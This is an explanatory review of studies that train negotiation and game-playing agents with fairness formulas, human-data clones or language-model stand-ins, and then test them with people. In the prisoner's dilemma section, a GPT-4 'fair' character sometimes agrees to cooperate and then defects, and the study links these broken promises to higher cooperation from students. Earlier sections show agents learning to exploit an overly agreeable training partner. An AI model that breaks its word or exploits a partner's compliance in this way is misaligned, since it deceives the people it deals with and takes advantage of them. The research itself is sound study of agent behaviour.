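Few researchers have used a fairness formula to build agents and then let people bargain with them. Two teams that did both used a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each player has their own point value for each type of item and cannot see the other's values. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Since the players often value different items, a good deal can give both well over 5 points.

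### A simulated user that agreed too easily

Chawla and colleagues started from a standard training method introduced in 2017. A neural network, called a behavioural clone, first learns to imitate recorded negotiations between people, in this case 5,808 conversations in English. The designer then makes two copies of the clone. One stays fixed and acts as a simulated user, while the other negotiates with it thousands of times and learns to score more points through reinforcement learning.

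The weakness of this method is that nearly 80 percent of the recordings end in a deal, so the clone learns to agree almost regardless of the terms. In one conversation, the only hat was worth 7 of the clone's 10 points and the two books were worth nothing to it. The agent asked for the hat and all the balls. The clone accepted, so the agent scored 8 and the clone scored 0. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with any envy would have refused if it had known the agent's score, because accepting has a utility of −8α.

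An agent that trains with such a partner earns more by demanding more and never learns that people may end the negotiation without a deal. When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands until the conversation reached its limit. Testing the agent with the clone would not reveal this problem, because the agent scores very well against the clone.

### Two rewards and three training partners

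Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies, changing the agent's reward and changing its training partner. The reward was either selfish, meaning the agent's own points, or fair, meaning the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α and β both set to 0.75. There were three possible partners: the clone, an agent already trained with the selfish reward, and an agent already trained with the fair reward. If a practice conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides scored zero.

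Combining the two rewards with the three partners produced six agents. Each agent negotiated in writing with 90 to 103 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person negotiated once. A walkaway counts as zero in the table's scores, except in the column for completed deals.

| Agent's reward | Trained with | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint points | Joint points in completed deals | Walkaways |
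|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Clone | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 12.35 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 12.67 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 12.01 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Clone | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 12.82 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 12.96 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 13.39 | 9.7% |

Training a selfish agent with the clone corresponds to the standard method, and about one person in five walked away from that agent. A conversation with another selfish agent, trained with a fair partner, shows how this happens. A person offered the agent a book worth 8 of its 10 points and wanted to keep the hat and the balls. The agent kept asking for the hat as well, which was worth 2 more points to it. The person walked away, and both scored zero.

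Only 5 or 6 percent of people walked away from agents trained with the fair reward, regardless of the training partner. Changing the training partner helped only the selfish agents, and only when the new partner was also selfish. An agent training with an equally stubborn partner scores nothing unless it gives way, so it has to learn to compromise. The selfish agent trained this way had about half as many walkaways as the standard agent and the highest joint score of the six. Roughly 70 percent of its gain in joint points over the standard agent came from losing fewer deals, and the rest from better deals.

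### Which differences are secure

The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner outscored the other two selfish agents by more than chance would easily explain. Its lead of 0.18 joint points over the best fair agent is well within the margin of error. A trial would need roughly 10,000 conversations with each agent to detect such a small difference reliably. People walked away from this agent at a higher rate (10 of 103) than from the three fair agents combined (16 of 294), but chance could explain that difference too.

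Selfish and fair agents did not differ significantly in the points they earned. Excluding walkaways, selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and fair agents 6.28, a significant difference. Selfish agents therefore got better terms when they reached a deal, but lost that advantage because they failed to reach some deals. People earned 5.73 points with fair agents and 5.16 with selfish ones, which was also a significant difference. It is misleading as a measure of the selfish reward, however, because people earned more with the selfish agent with the selfish partner than with any fair agent.

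People also rated how satisfied they were and how much they liked their opponent. They gave the fair agents clearly higher ratings on both scales. Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner received ratings closest to those of the fair agents.

The fair agents reached deals quickly, and both sides may have scored lower as a result. Conversations with fair agents averaged between four and five messages, compared with six to nine for selfish agents. In one case, a person asked for the hat, worth 8 points to them, and two of the three books, worth nothing to them. The fair agent accepted at once and scored 4. If it had asked for all the books, each side could have scored 8. The agent's own reward was 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1 for the deal it accepted and would have been 8 for the better one. But the agent couldn't see the person's values, so it would have had to haggle to discover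 the better deal.

The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner haggled more productively. In one negotiation, it first asked for the ball and a book worth all 10 of the person's points, then settled for the ball and two of the three hats. The agent scored 7 and the person 10. As shown earlier, the fair reward is lower for this result than for 5 points each.

### Changing the reward or changing the partner

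Both remedies worked, but the fair reward makes an agent less demanding with everyone, including people who would exploit it. In tests between programs, selfish agents trained with the clone or a fair partner exploited the agents trained with the fair reward. A selfish agent trained with a stubborn partner, by contrast, gives way only to avoid losing the deal.

The trial also gives some indirect evidence about Fehr–Schmidt stand-ins. The fair training partner used the Fehr–Schmidt formula as its reward, and the selfish agent that trained with it had the most walkaways and the lowest joint score. The difference from the agent trained with the clone is too small to be reliable, but there is no sign that the fair partner was better. A partner that learns from a fairness reward can apparently be as easy to exploit as one that copies people.

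A Fehr–Schmidt responder in the ultimatum game might have been a tougher partner, because it sees both payoffs and can refuse a low share. The fair agent could not see the other side's points, so it had no direct way to recognize and refuse a low share. The partner that worked best had no concern for fairness, but it could hold out for a better deal. In training, a credible risk of losing the deal seems to have mattered more than the partner's motive for refusing.

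Chawla and colleagues took the natural next step of trying to train an agent with varied partners, but the training became unstable. They suspect the conversations were too short for the agent to work out which kind of partner it faced. In the ultimatum game, drawing a new partner from a varied population works well in theory.

Several features of the trial make the exact numbers uncertain. The trial used only one trained network for each combination of reward and partner, and another training run might have changed the ranking. Participants also had little money to lose by walking away. They received $2 whatever happened, plus a chance to win one of fifteen $10 prizes that depended on performance and effort. The prizes average about 26 cents for each of the 583 conversations. In nearly 30 percent of conversations, the person and the agent entered different final deals, and the researchers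 resolved these cases by hand. The standard agent's walkaway rate is high compared with the other agents', but about a fifth of the original conversations between people also ended without a deal, so the agent's rate is not obviously higher than people's own.

### An agent selected for fairness

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents for the same game without human data. A growing pool of negotiating strategies took the place of people in training. In each cycle, their program trained a new strategy as an approximate best response to a mixture of the existing ones, then added it to the pool.

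The program chose moves by tree search. It guessed the other side's hidden values, simulated many ways the negotiation could continue and favoured moves that led to good results. The researchers tried four definitions of a good result: the agent's own points, the total points, the agent's points adjusted for inequity aversion, and the product of both sides' gains over having no deal. Because both sides score zero without a deal, the last is one side's score multiplied by the other's.

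The team held a tournament among 113 agents to choose which ones to test with people. They selected two "competitive" agents that earned the most for themselves, a "cooperative" one that did best for both sides, and a "fair" one with the smallest difference between the two sides' scores. A fifth agent had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without tree search.

The trial took place on Prolific. People made offers by choosing numbers from menus instead of writing messages, and each point earned them 10 cents. A game lasted at most ten turns or two minutes. In the final data, 129 people played 547 games with the agents, and another 217 people played 483 games with each other.

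| Agent | What its search tried to increase | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of both (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without search | (no search) | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 (5.82 to 6.56) |
| Competitive 1 | Own points adjusted for inequity aversion | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 (4.93 to 5.76) |
| Competitive 2 | Own points | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 (5.33 to 6.12) |
| Cooperative | Product of both sides' gains | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 (6.11 to 6.75) |
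| Fair | Product of both sides' gains | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 (6.34 to 7.01) |
| Another person | | 6.93 | | 6.93 (6.72 to 7.14) |

People earned the most with the "fair" agent, and its combined average came closest to that of two people. But "fair" describes how the researchers chose the agent, not its objective. The product of both sides' gains is 25 for a 5–5 deal and 70 for a 7–10 deal, so a search based on this product selects the 7–10 deal, which is better for both. Inequity aversion, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, can favor the 5–5 deal instead. The agent's success is therefore evidence for the product of gains rather than for the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

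The agent's results with people were also unequal. People averaged 1.41 points more than it did, the widest gap for any of the five agents. In the tournament, its results depended on its opponent. It averaged 6.59 points to the cooperative agent's 6.64, but only 4.19 to the second competitive agent's 6.86. A designer who saw only the result with the cooperative agent would expect equal deals and miss how much more the "fair" agent concedes to a tougher opponent.

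The agent whose search included inequity aversion had the lowest combined average. The gap between this agent and the "fair" one can't be attributed to the formula alone, because they also made their final decisions differently. The "fair" agent ran a new search during each game, while the other drew on strategies already in its pool.

The two competitive agents are a closer comparison because they made decisions in the same way and used similar rules for mixing strategies, but only one agent's search included inequity aversion. People averaged 5.14 points with that agent and 6.00 with the other, and the intervals barely overlap. This suggests that adding inequity aversion did not help people and may have hurt them. One possible reason is that the envy term makes an agent resist deals in which the other side gains more. The cooperative and "fair" agents differed only in how they mixed strategies,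 and their combined averages were too close to tell apart.

The tournament was also a poor guide to which agents would earn the most with people. The two competitive agents were chosen because they earned the most against other programs, but they earned the least against people. The intervals for the agents' scores overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

The researchers excluded games that timed out, which could affect their comparison with human pairs. Timeouts ended 15.2 percent of games with agents and 6.3 percent of games between people. Players had no button for walking away, so someone who disliked an agent's offers could let the time run out. Some players who timed out may just have been slow, particularly since each agent waited about ten seconds before moving. If every timeout counted as zero, and timeouts were equally common with all five agents, the "fair" agent's combined average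 would fall from 6.69 to about 5.7, and the average for human pairs from 6.93 to about 6.5.

Of the 483 games between people that finished, 482 ended in a deal, compared with nearly 80 percent of the recorded conversations that Chawla and colleagues used. The items and scoring were essentially the same, so the difference must come from things like the menus, the payment, the exclusions or the participants. A walkaway rate from one version of a game is a poor target for a model that stands in for people in another version. The game screens also called every opponent "the other player", so these results may not carry over to games where people know they are playing a machine and treat it less generously.

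### A fair character that sometimes broke its word

A designer can also ask a language model to be fair instead of training it on a fairness formula. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one of three characters. The cooperative character cared about both players' payoffs, and the selfish one cared only about its own. The fair character wanted to maximise its own payoff but also cared about fairness, and it was instructed to put its own feelings and benefits somewhat ahead of the other player's.

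The participants were 1,152 students in computer laboratories at five Chinese universities. They played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 10. Before each choice, each player sent the other two messages. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Half the students knew whether they faced people or machines, and the table shows the results for that half.

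| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Students who then defected | Agents that then defected | Student cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | | |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 4 points lower (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 17 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 27 points lower |

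Only the fair agent came close to matching human partners. It was "imperfect" because it sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, though much less often than the students did. Experts who read the model's written reasoning attributed these broken promises mainly to caution about risk and a dislike of inequality.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula does not predict this pattern. If a partner cooperates, cooperating has a utility of 70 and defecting 80 − 70β, so anyone with β above 1/7 should cooperate. A player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate should be more willing to do so when the partner is more reliable. The cooperative agent never broke a promise, so it should have received at least as much cooperation as the fair one, but more than two thirds of students defected after reaching an agreement with it. A β close to zero towards machines would explain why students exploited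 the cooperative agent, but not why they treated the fair agent better.

Across all three agents, students cooperated most when their partners broke a few promises, and less when partners broke none or many. Wang and colleagues suggest that occasional broken promises make an agent seem more like a person, who cooperates but won't be taken advantage of. But they did not vary broken promises separately from the agent's other traits. The increase in cooperation from no broken promises to a few may just reflect other differences between the cooperative and fair agents' messages and behaviour.

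The location of the sessions is a more serious problem. Among students who knew what kind of partner they had, those who met the fair agent were all in Xi'an, while those who met people or the other agents were in Kunming. About 68 percent of students in the fair agent's groups were women, compared with 48 percent in the groups that met people. Differences in how students treated the fair agent and human partners could therefore partly reflect differences between the students themselves. The finding that students exploited the cooperative agent is more secure, because the groups with human and cooperative partners were both in Kunming.

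The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. Among these students, the group with human partners and the group with the fair agent were both in Xi'an, and their cooperation rates differed by 2 percentage points. This supports the claim that a fair agent can match a human partner when its identity is not disclosed. However, the fair agent's advantage over the cooperative one fell from 13 points to 4 and was no longer significant, so the evidence that a fair character works better than a purely cooperative one is weaker.

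The students who knew they faced machines rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than the fair agent, but cooperated with it less than with the fair agent. The higher ratings that Chawla and colleagues found for agents with a fair reward may be valuable in themselves, but they do not show that people will treat those agents well when they have a chance to exploit them.

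### When generosity attracts partners

Kim, Chi and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Negotiating Agents in Dynamic Games*, studied an ultimatum game in which people could choose whom to deal with, unlike in the trials described so far. Five players played 20 rounds. In every round, each player had $10 to split and chose one of the others to receive an offer. A player could therefore earn money from their own offer and from any offers they received.

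The researchers built ten groups of four programs each. In six groups, the programs were stand-ins for people, with a fairness threshold that changed with experience. The researchers set their parameters using earlier games between people, including the highest scorers at a university and at an academic conference. The other four groups followed different rules, such as returning whatever another player had last offered. People recruited online then played as the fifth player in 20 games against each group. Afterwards, several programs took the fifth player's place in 1,000 simulated games per group.

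The best program estimated how much a generous offer would increase its chance of receiving offers in return. For example, offering another player an extra dollar pays off if it raises the chance that the player will offer the program $5 in the next round by more than 20 percentage points, even if the player would have accepted the lower offer. An agent can't learn this from a simulated responder with a fixed α and no choice of partner.

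This program earned more than people did in nine of the ten groups. In seven of those nine, it led by an average of $16.60 to $65.70 over the whole game, in which a player would average $200 if everyone accepted every offer. It earned $11.70 less than people in a group whose members followed a fixed policy, presumably because generosity could not win it more offers there.

The program was better than people only at playing with other programs, although the study's subtitle describes this as outperforming human behaviour. Kim and colleagues did not test the program with human partners. If real people respond less reliably to generosity than the programs that stood in for them, some of its investment would be wasted. The human averages are also uncertain because each comes from only 20 games.

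### Short games and a missing comparison

All of these games were short. Participants had one conversation, played a few two-minute games or met a new partner in every round, except in the 2012 study, where they stayed with the same group for 20 rounds. An agent that people can exploit may look good in a single negotiation because they have no time to find its weakness. A stubborn agent may also benefit, since nobody can refuse to deal with it again. Both Deal or No Deal trials and the 2012 study recruited people online, and the prisoner's dilemma study used students. None of them tested people who bargain for a living or who had a large sum at stake.

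Games between players of the same kind cannot show how people and AI agents would treat each other. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and AI agents in a game about trading chips. Some agents based on GPT-4o gained as much as people by making generous proposals, which other language-model agents readily accepted. Agents that used Bayesian calculations gained the most, even though many of their proposed trades failed. People made fairly restrained demands even though they were anonymous and had no future dealings to protect, but the study does not show whether they would be as restrained towards machines.

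None of these trials trained an agent with simulated people whose α and β came from human data and then tested the agent with real people. Chawla and colleagues used the Fehr–Schmidt formula as a reward and trained some agents with partners that had learned from it. Li and colleagues put inequity aversion inside one agent's search and used a simple measure of inequality to select another agent. Wang and colleagues described fairness in words. The simulated people in the 2012 study came from human data, but they used a moving threshold instead of the formula.

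In a fairly simple direct test, a designer could train identical agents to make ultimatum offers to one of three partners: a single average Fehr–Schmidt responder, a varied population of such responders, or a model fitted to recorded acceptances and rejections. The designer would repeat the training several times with each partner, then have the agents make offers to people who could see both payoffs. Because only the training partner would differ, the agents' earnings and rejection rates would show whether the Fehr–Schmidt responders had prepared them for people as well as the fitted model had.

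## Substitutes learned from human data

A designer with enough recorded human choices can train a substitute to imitate them instead of using a fairness formula. The imitation model that Chawla and colleagues used was a poor example of this approach because it agreed to almost anything. Other researchers have had better results with imitation, and some use language models, which can play games that have no recorded human choices. None of them tested a learned substitute against the Fehr–Schmidt formula, so any comparison must rely on indirect evidence.

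### Copying players who share a resource

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) used clones to design a policy for sharing a common resource. Four players draw on a field of up to 200 flowers. In each round, a manager gives out flowers, and each player decides how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. The returned flowers grow in number by 40 percent and go back into the field. If everyone receives 50 flowers and returns about 36, the field recovers fully and each player earns about 14. A player who returns fewer earns more in that round, but the game ends if the field runs out.

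The researchers first recorded 537 games in which people played under many managers, including some that gave out flowers at random and an early version of a learned manager. They then trained neural networks, or clones, to predict how much a player would return, based on the current offers, what everyone had returned in the previous round and the size of the field. The networks also had a memory, so their predictions could depend on earlier rounds. Next, a new manager played with four clones and learned by RL to increase the players' total earnings over 40 rounds. Finally, new groups of people played under the trained manager or one of three fixed rules, with 40 groups for each.

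The equal rule gave everyone the same number of flowers. The proportional rule gave each player a share based on how much they had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule averaged the two. The Gini coefficients in the table are for players' total earnings.

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
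| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned manager | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Players earned roughly 150 percent more in total with the learned manager than with the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules. The learned manager also kept more players active than the equal and proportional rules did, but not significantly more than the mixed rule.

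Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in every later round. The learned manager usually withheld flowers from such a player for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the field was full.

The manager would probably not have learned this from a simple Fehr–Schmidt stand-in. Under the equal rule, a returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers, which gives each player 0.35 in the next round. A player who looks only one round ahead therefore faces a public goods game with m = 0.35 and contributes nothing unless β is above 0.65. The highest β in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution is 0.6, so the whole population would return nothing and the game would end at once. Most real groups also exhausted the field under this rule, but more slowly. The clones, whose results closely matched people's, lasted 32 rounds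 on average. Temporary exclusion also works only if it changes what a player does afterwards, so the manager would gain nothing by using it on a stand-in without memory.

The clones also passed a test on a rule that no game in their training data had used. After studying the learned manager, the researchers wrote a simpler rule in which the weight on equal sharing is (R/200)²², where R is the number of flowers in the field. They used the clones to choose the exponent. The rule shares equally when the field is full. The weight falls to 0.32 at 190 flowers and 0.10 at 180, where most flowers go to the players who returned the most. The clones correctly predicted that people would earn about as much with this rule as with the learned manager.

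An agent can also find mistakes in a clone by leading it into situations the recordings do not cover. Koster and colleagues later trained new clones on 990 games, including games with the first learned manager, and used them to train a second manager. People earned more with this manager than with the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They still preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. However, they had received a clear explanation of the rule, while the description of the learned manager gave only its goal.

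These clones may have been more useful than the over-agreeable negotiator because the recordings covered both good and bad managers, so the networks had many examples of people refusing to cooperate. The manager was also rewarded for the players' total earnings, so it had less to gain by exploiting an overly generous clone than an agent bargaining for itself would.

The project followed *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), in which some of the same researchers trained a program to divide the proceeds of a public goods game so as to win the most votes from players. The policy that attracted votes combined progressive redistribution with sanctions. An agent can be judged by votes instead of a fairness formula, so the designer does not have to define fairness in advance. The later study used total earnings instead, and its players' preference for the simple rule shows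 that votes and earnings can rank policies differently.

### Searching for difficult partners

A designer can also generate varied partners and concentrate training on those the agent works badly with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this for Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup together in a small kitchen.

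The researchers began with recordings of simulated agents playing together. They trained a generative model to turn a short list of numbers into a partner with a particular style of play, then froze it. A second program searched for lists that produced difficult partners by comparing each partner's score with a copy of itself to its score with the agent being trained. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent, the difference of 60 suggests that the agent has something to learn. A partner that stands in a corner scores zero with anyone, so the difference is zero and the search does not favor it. When the researchers had the program search only for low scores, it found partners that stood in a corner.

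Forty people then played six rounds each, with a different agent in every round. In the harder of two kitchens, where players could make soup from tomatoes or onions, teams with the new agent scored 38 percent more than teams with the previous best agent. In the other kitchen, the difference was not significant. The training partners came from simulated agents, so this result shows that varied partners can prepare an agent to play with people even without human recordings.

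Fairness plays little part in this game because both players receive the same reward. The envy and guilt terms are always zero, so a Fehr–Schmidt partner would behave like a selfish one. The difficulty of playing with a partner comes from its habits, such as which ingredient it picks up first.

Before the method could train a bargaining agent, its search for the worst case would have to take account of how common each type of responder is. The 1999 distribution has four types, and an agent's loss with each is how much less it earns than it would with the best possible offer to that type. An agent that offers one third loses 5/9 of the sum with the most envious type, who refuses. Offering 4/9 reduces the largest loss to 4/9, which occurs with people who would have accepted almost nothing. A search for the worst case therefore pushes the agent towards 4/9. But as shown earlier, this offer earns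 less on average than one third does, because the most envious people are rare.

### Asking a language model to play the person

A designer can use a language model without making new recordings, by describing the game and asking the model to choose. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave a 2024 version of GPT-4o the games that 112 people had played in Van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. In the sequential prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. It offered an equal split in 96 percent of ultimatum games, compared with 51 percent for people.

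The trust games allow a rough comparison with the Fehr–Schmidt formula. As in the trust game described earlier, the first player can take a safe 30 points for each player or trust the second to share. If sharing gives each player R points, and keeping gives the second player T and the first player S, then under the formula the second player shares when β is above (T − R) / (T − S). The last column applies this condition to the 1999 distribution.

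| Points each if shared | Second and first player's points if not shared | People who shared | GPT-4o | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 and 20 | 27% | 86% | 40% |
| 50 | 90 and 10 | 18% | 88% | 40% |
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 35% | 100% | 40% |
| 60 | 90 and 10 | 25% | 98% | 40% |
| 70 | 80 and 20 | 51% | 100% | 70% |
| 70 | 90 and 10 | 40% | 98% | 40% to 70% |

The last row gives a range because people with β = 0.25 are indifferent in that game. The formula is wrong by 12 to 17 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o by 62. Always guessing 33 percent, the overall average for people in these games, would have been wrong by only 9 points. So even a small amount of data from the right kind of game can give better predictions than a formula with borrowed parameters.

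GPT-4o's mistakes would lead an agent trained with it to trust in all six games, although the safe choice earns more with people in three of them. In the second game in the table, the agent would expect to earn about 45 points by trusting, but with people it would earn about 17, less than the 30 from the safe choice.

GPT-4o also responded less than people did to changes in the payoffs. When the second player could keep 80 points, raising the shared payoff from 50 to 70 increased sharing among people from 27 to 51 percent. GPT-4o already shared so often that its rate could not rise much. Lu and colleagues fitted a model with envy (α), guilt (β) and a Kantian term to all the games. They estimated an α of 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people, and a β of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people.

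Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, made the opposite mistake and almost never cooperated, although they did accept ultimatum offers. What an agent learned about human trust would therefore depend on which model its designer chose.

Language models can also fail to reproduce how people's behaviour changes during a game. In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models played a ten-round public goods game. People contribute less to this game over time, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size. The models also kept contributing in the last round when the instructions identified it. An agent trained with them would be unprepared for when real groups stop cooperating.

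### Putting a theory into the prompt

Instructions based on a theory of behaviour can make a language model's behaviour more realistic. Manning and Horton tested this with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of its games, while people's requests varied much more.

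The researchers wrote ten prompts, most of which described players who think a certain number of steps ahead. They used data from 108 people to find the mixture of prompts that best reproduced human choices. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of choices have the same distribution. The divergence fell from 2.7 without these prompts to 0.3 with them.

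A good fit to one game is weak evidence that a model will predict behavior in other games. The researchers showed this with prompts that told the model to pick a particular number. The best mixture of these prompts reproduced the original data perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o in two variants of the game. The theory-based mixture reduced the error from 0.93 to 0.15 in one of these variants and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. In four new games with 955 people, it reduced the error by 53 to 73 percent.

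For the largest test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games with different ranges, bonuses and rules. In a preregistered experiment, 4,500 people each played one of 1,500 games drawn at random from this family. In the average game, the theory-based agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as standard game-theoretic equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as a well-known model of limited reasoning.

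These games mostly test how people anticipate each other, and the fairness formula was not among the benchmarks. Separately, the researchers put numerical traits into a prompt and fitted them to the allocation games of Charness and Rabin. They report that this also reduced errors in new experiments, but the comparison was again with plain GPT-4o. It remains an open question whether a language model applies such numbers better than a calculator that evaluates the formula.

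### Describing people by their traits

Jackson and colleagues' trait descriptions are lists of scores from 1 to 5, called type vectors. They searched for the scores that best reproduced 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles, including both roles in the ultimatum game. Many of the decisions came from classrooms and involved no money. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust together reproduced most of the variation across all the roles. Fairness was not one of these three traits, although it was the best single trait for dictators and ultimatum responders.

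The researchers also tested whether scores fitted to a person's choices in at least four roles could predict the same person's choice in another. The Fehr–Schmidt formula largely failed a similar test in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues. The benchmark was a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the role being predicted. The average error was 1.11 times the benchmark's for the type vectors and 1.43 times for picking another person's choice at random.

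The type vectors would score about 74 percent on the completeness scale, with the random pick as the naive rule. This is probably too high, because guessing the same middling choice for everyone is usually more accurate than picking at random, and because the researchers used whichever number of traits worked best in each role. Also, no set of scores matched 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles to within an average error of 10 percent.

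A designer who raises the score for a trait, such as "fairness", cannot assume that only that trait will change. Even irrelevant traits, such as how much milk someone takes in coffee, improved the fit somewhat, because changing the score made the model's choices more varied.

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked which facts about people help a language model simulate them. Their program used records of earlier games to score each player on up to 30 features, with evidence for each score. The researchers then tested which features made simulations more realistic, and checked the best ones on new people and new versions of the games. On their scale of realism, an uninformed guess scores 0 and a second group of people would score about 100.

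| Game | Best single feature | With that feature | With all features | With no profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contributing less after others behave badly | 65.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 |
| Three-way bargaining | Proposing trades that involve many items | 77.5 | 53.1 | 40.5 |
| Variants of the 11–20 game | Responding to payoffs | 73.5 | 70.8 | 12.2 |

The bargaining data came from the chip-trading experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. In that game, a stand-in built with a single feature about people worked clearly better than one built with all 20. In the other two games, the difference was too small to be reliable.

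The best feature for public goods games resembles the effect of a high α on contributors who face free riders, but it describes their response directly and leaves open whether envy, anger or caution causes it.

Profiles did not always carry over to other games. When Na and colleagues used the best feature from the 11–20 games to simulate public goods games, the score fell to −68, far worse than with no profile. Even within the 11–20 games, the simulated players made each request about as often as people did overall, but often under the wrong payoff rules. When the researchers scored each set of rules separately, the model did better without a profile. An agent trained with these players could learn the right average response and still misjudge how people would react to a change in incentives.

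### Combining a formula with data

A hybrid model takes its basic structure from a behavioural formula and uses data to correct it. One simple version treats the formula's prediction as a small number of earlier observations. Under the 1999 distribution, 60 percent of people accept an offer of a quarter of the sum. A designer could give this prediction the weight of ten responses, six acceptances and four rejections. If 8 of 20 real people then accept such an offer, the estimate becomes (6 + 8) / (10 + 20), or about 47 percent. If 80 of 200 accept, it becomes 41 percent, close to the observed 40. The formula has the most influence when data are scarce and gradually less as data accumulate.

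The formula can also use data on one offer to predict responses to others. Someone who refuses 30 percent should refuse 20 percent as well. A table that counted each offer separately would need data on both.

A more ambitious hybrid lets the parameters change with the situation. For example, a learned model could raise α when the proposer has passed over an equal split, or lower β when the partner is a machine, and the formula would then turn these values into choices. Manning and Horton cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who used machine learning to estimate a behavioural model's parameters in this way, with data from more than 2,000 simple games. Manning and Horton could not use this approach for their 883,320 games because they lacked a large, representative set of human choices.

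Theory can also supply the training examples for a language model. Lu and colleagues calculated the best choices under explicit utility functions and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the reasoning and the choices. One utility function counted only the agent's own earnings, and another added a Kantian motive. The two trained models later set different prices in a simulated market, so the training affected behaviour beyond the original games. The study aimed to control an agent's preferences rather than to imitate people, but a designer could try the same method with a measured distribution of α and β to create simulated people who negotiate in English and respond to payoffs more as real people do.

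### When two parameters should be enough

The clearest advantage of the Fehr–Schmidt formula is that it needs little data. A designer can estimate a person's α from one list of ultimatum responses, while Koster and colleagues trained their first clones on up to 86,000 decisions. With only a few dozen choices, a large network would probably memorise noise. The Zurich experiment partly supports this, because three types predicted new choices almost as well as individual estimates did. But nobody has tested a formula against a network on small fairness datasets.

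The formula should also have an advantage over clones in a new game. The clones in the flower game take nine numbers as input, none of which has any meaning in an ultimatum game. The formula needs only the payoffs, although a simulated first mover would also need expectations about the other player. A language model can also play a new game, so it is a more serious competitor than the clones. The trust game results above favour the formula over an unprompted GPT-4o, but they cover only one older model and one type of game. A newer model with prompts fitted to human data might well do better.

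The formula is also easier for a designer to inspect than a network. Anyone can calculate from it that a responder with α = 1 rejects offers below a third of the total, and that no responder rejects an even split. Finding the same limits in a network would take many test offers. Designers would probably catch more mistakes with the formula, but no study has measured whether they do.

The formula should do worse than clones when designers have many recordings of the game the agent will play, especially if people's choices depend on earlier rounds or on wording. Clones worked under these conditions in the flower game, but that study did not test a fairness formula. Jackson and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of such recordings varies. Their benchmark, which learned from the game it was predicting, was usually more accurate than type vectors fitted to other games, but the type vectors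 did slightly better in two of the ten roles.

Recordings help only if they include what people do when an agent treats them badly. A designer with recordings of thousands of successful negotiations and almost no refusals might get a more realistic partner from the fairness formula, which rejects low offers when given both payoffs. Recording how people respond to a few hundred deliberately low offers would probably improve either kind of stand-in more than collecting thousands of further agreements.
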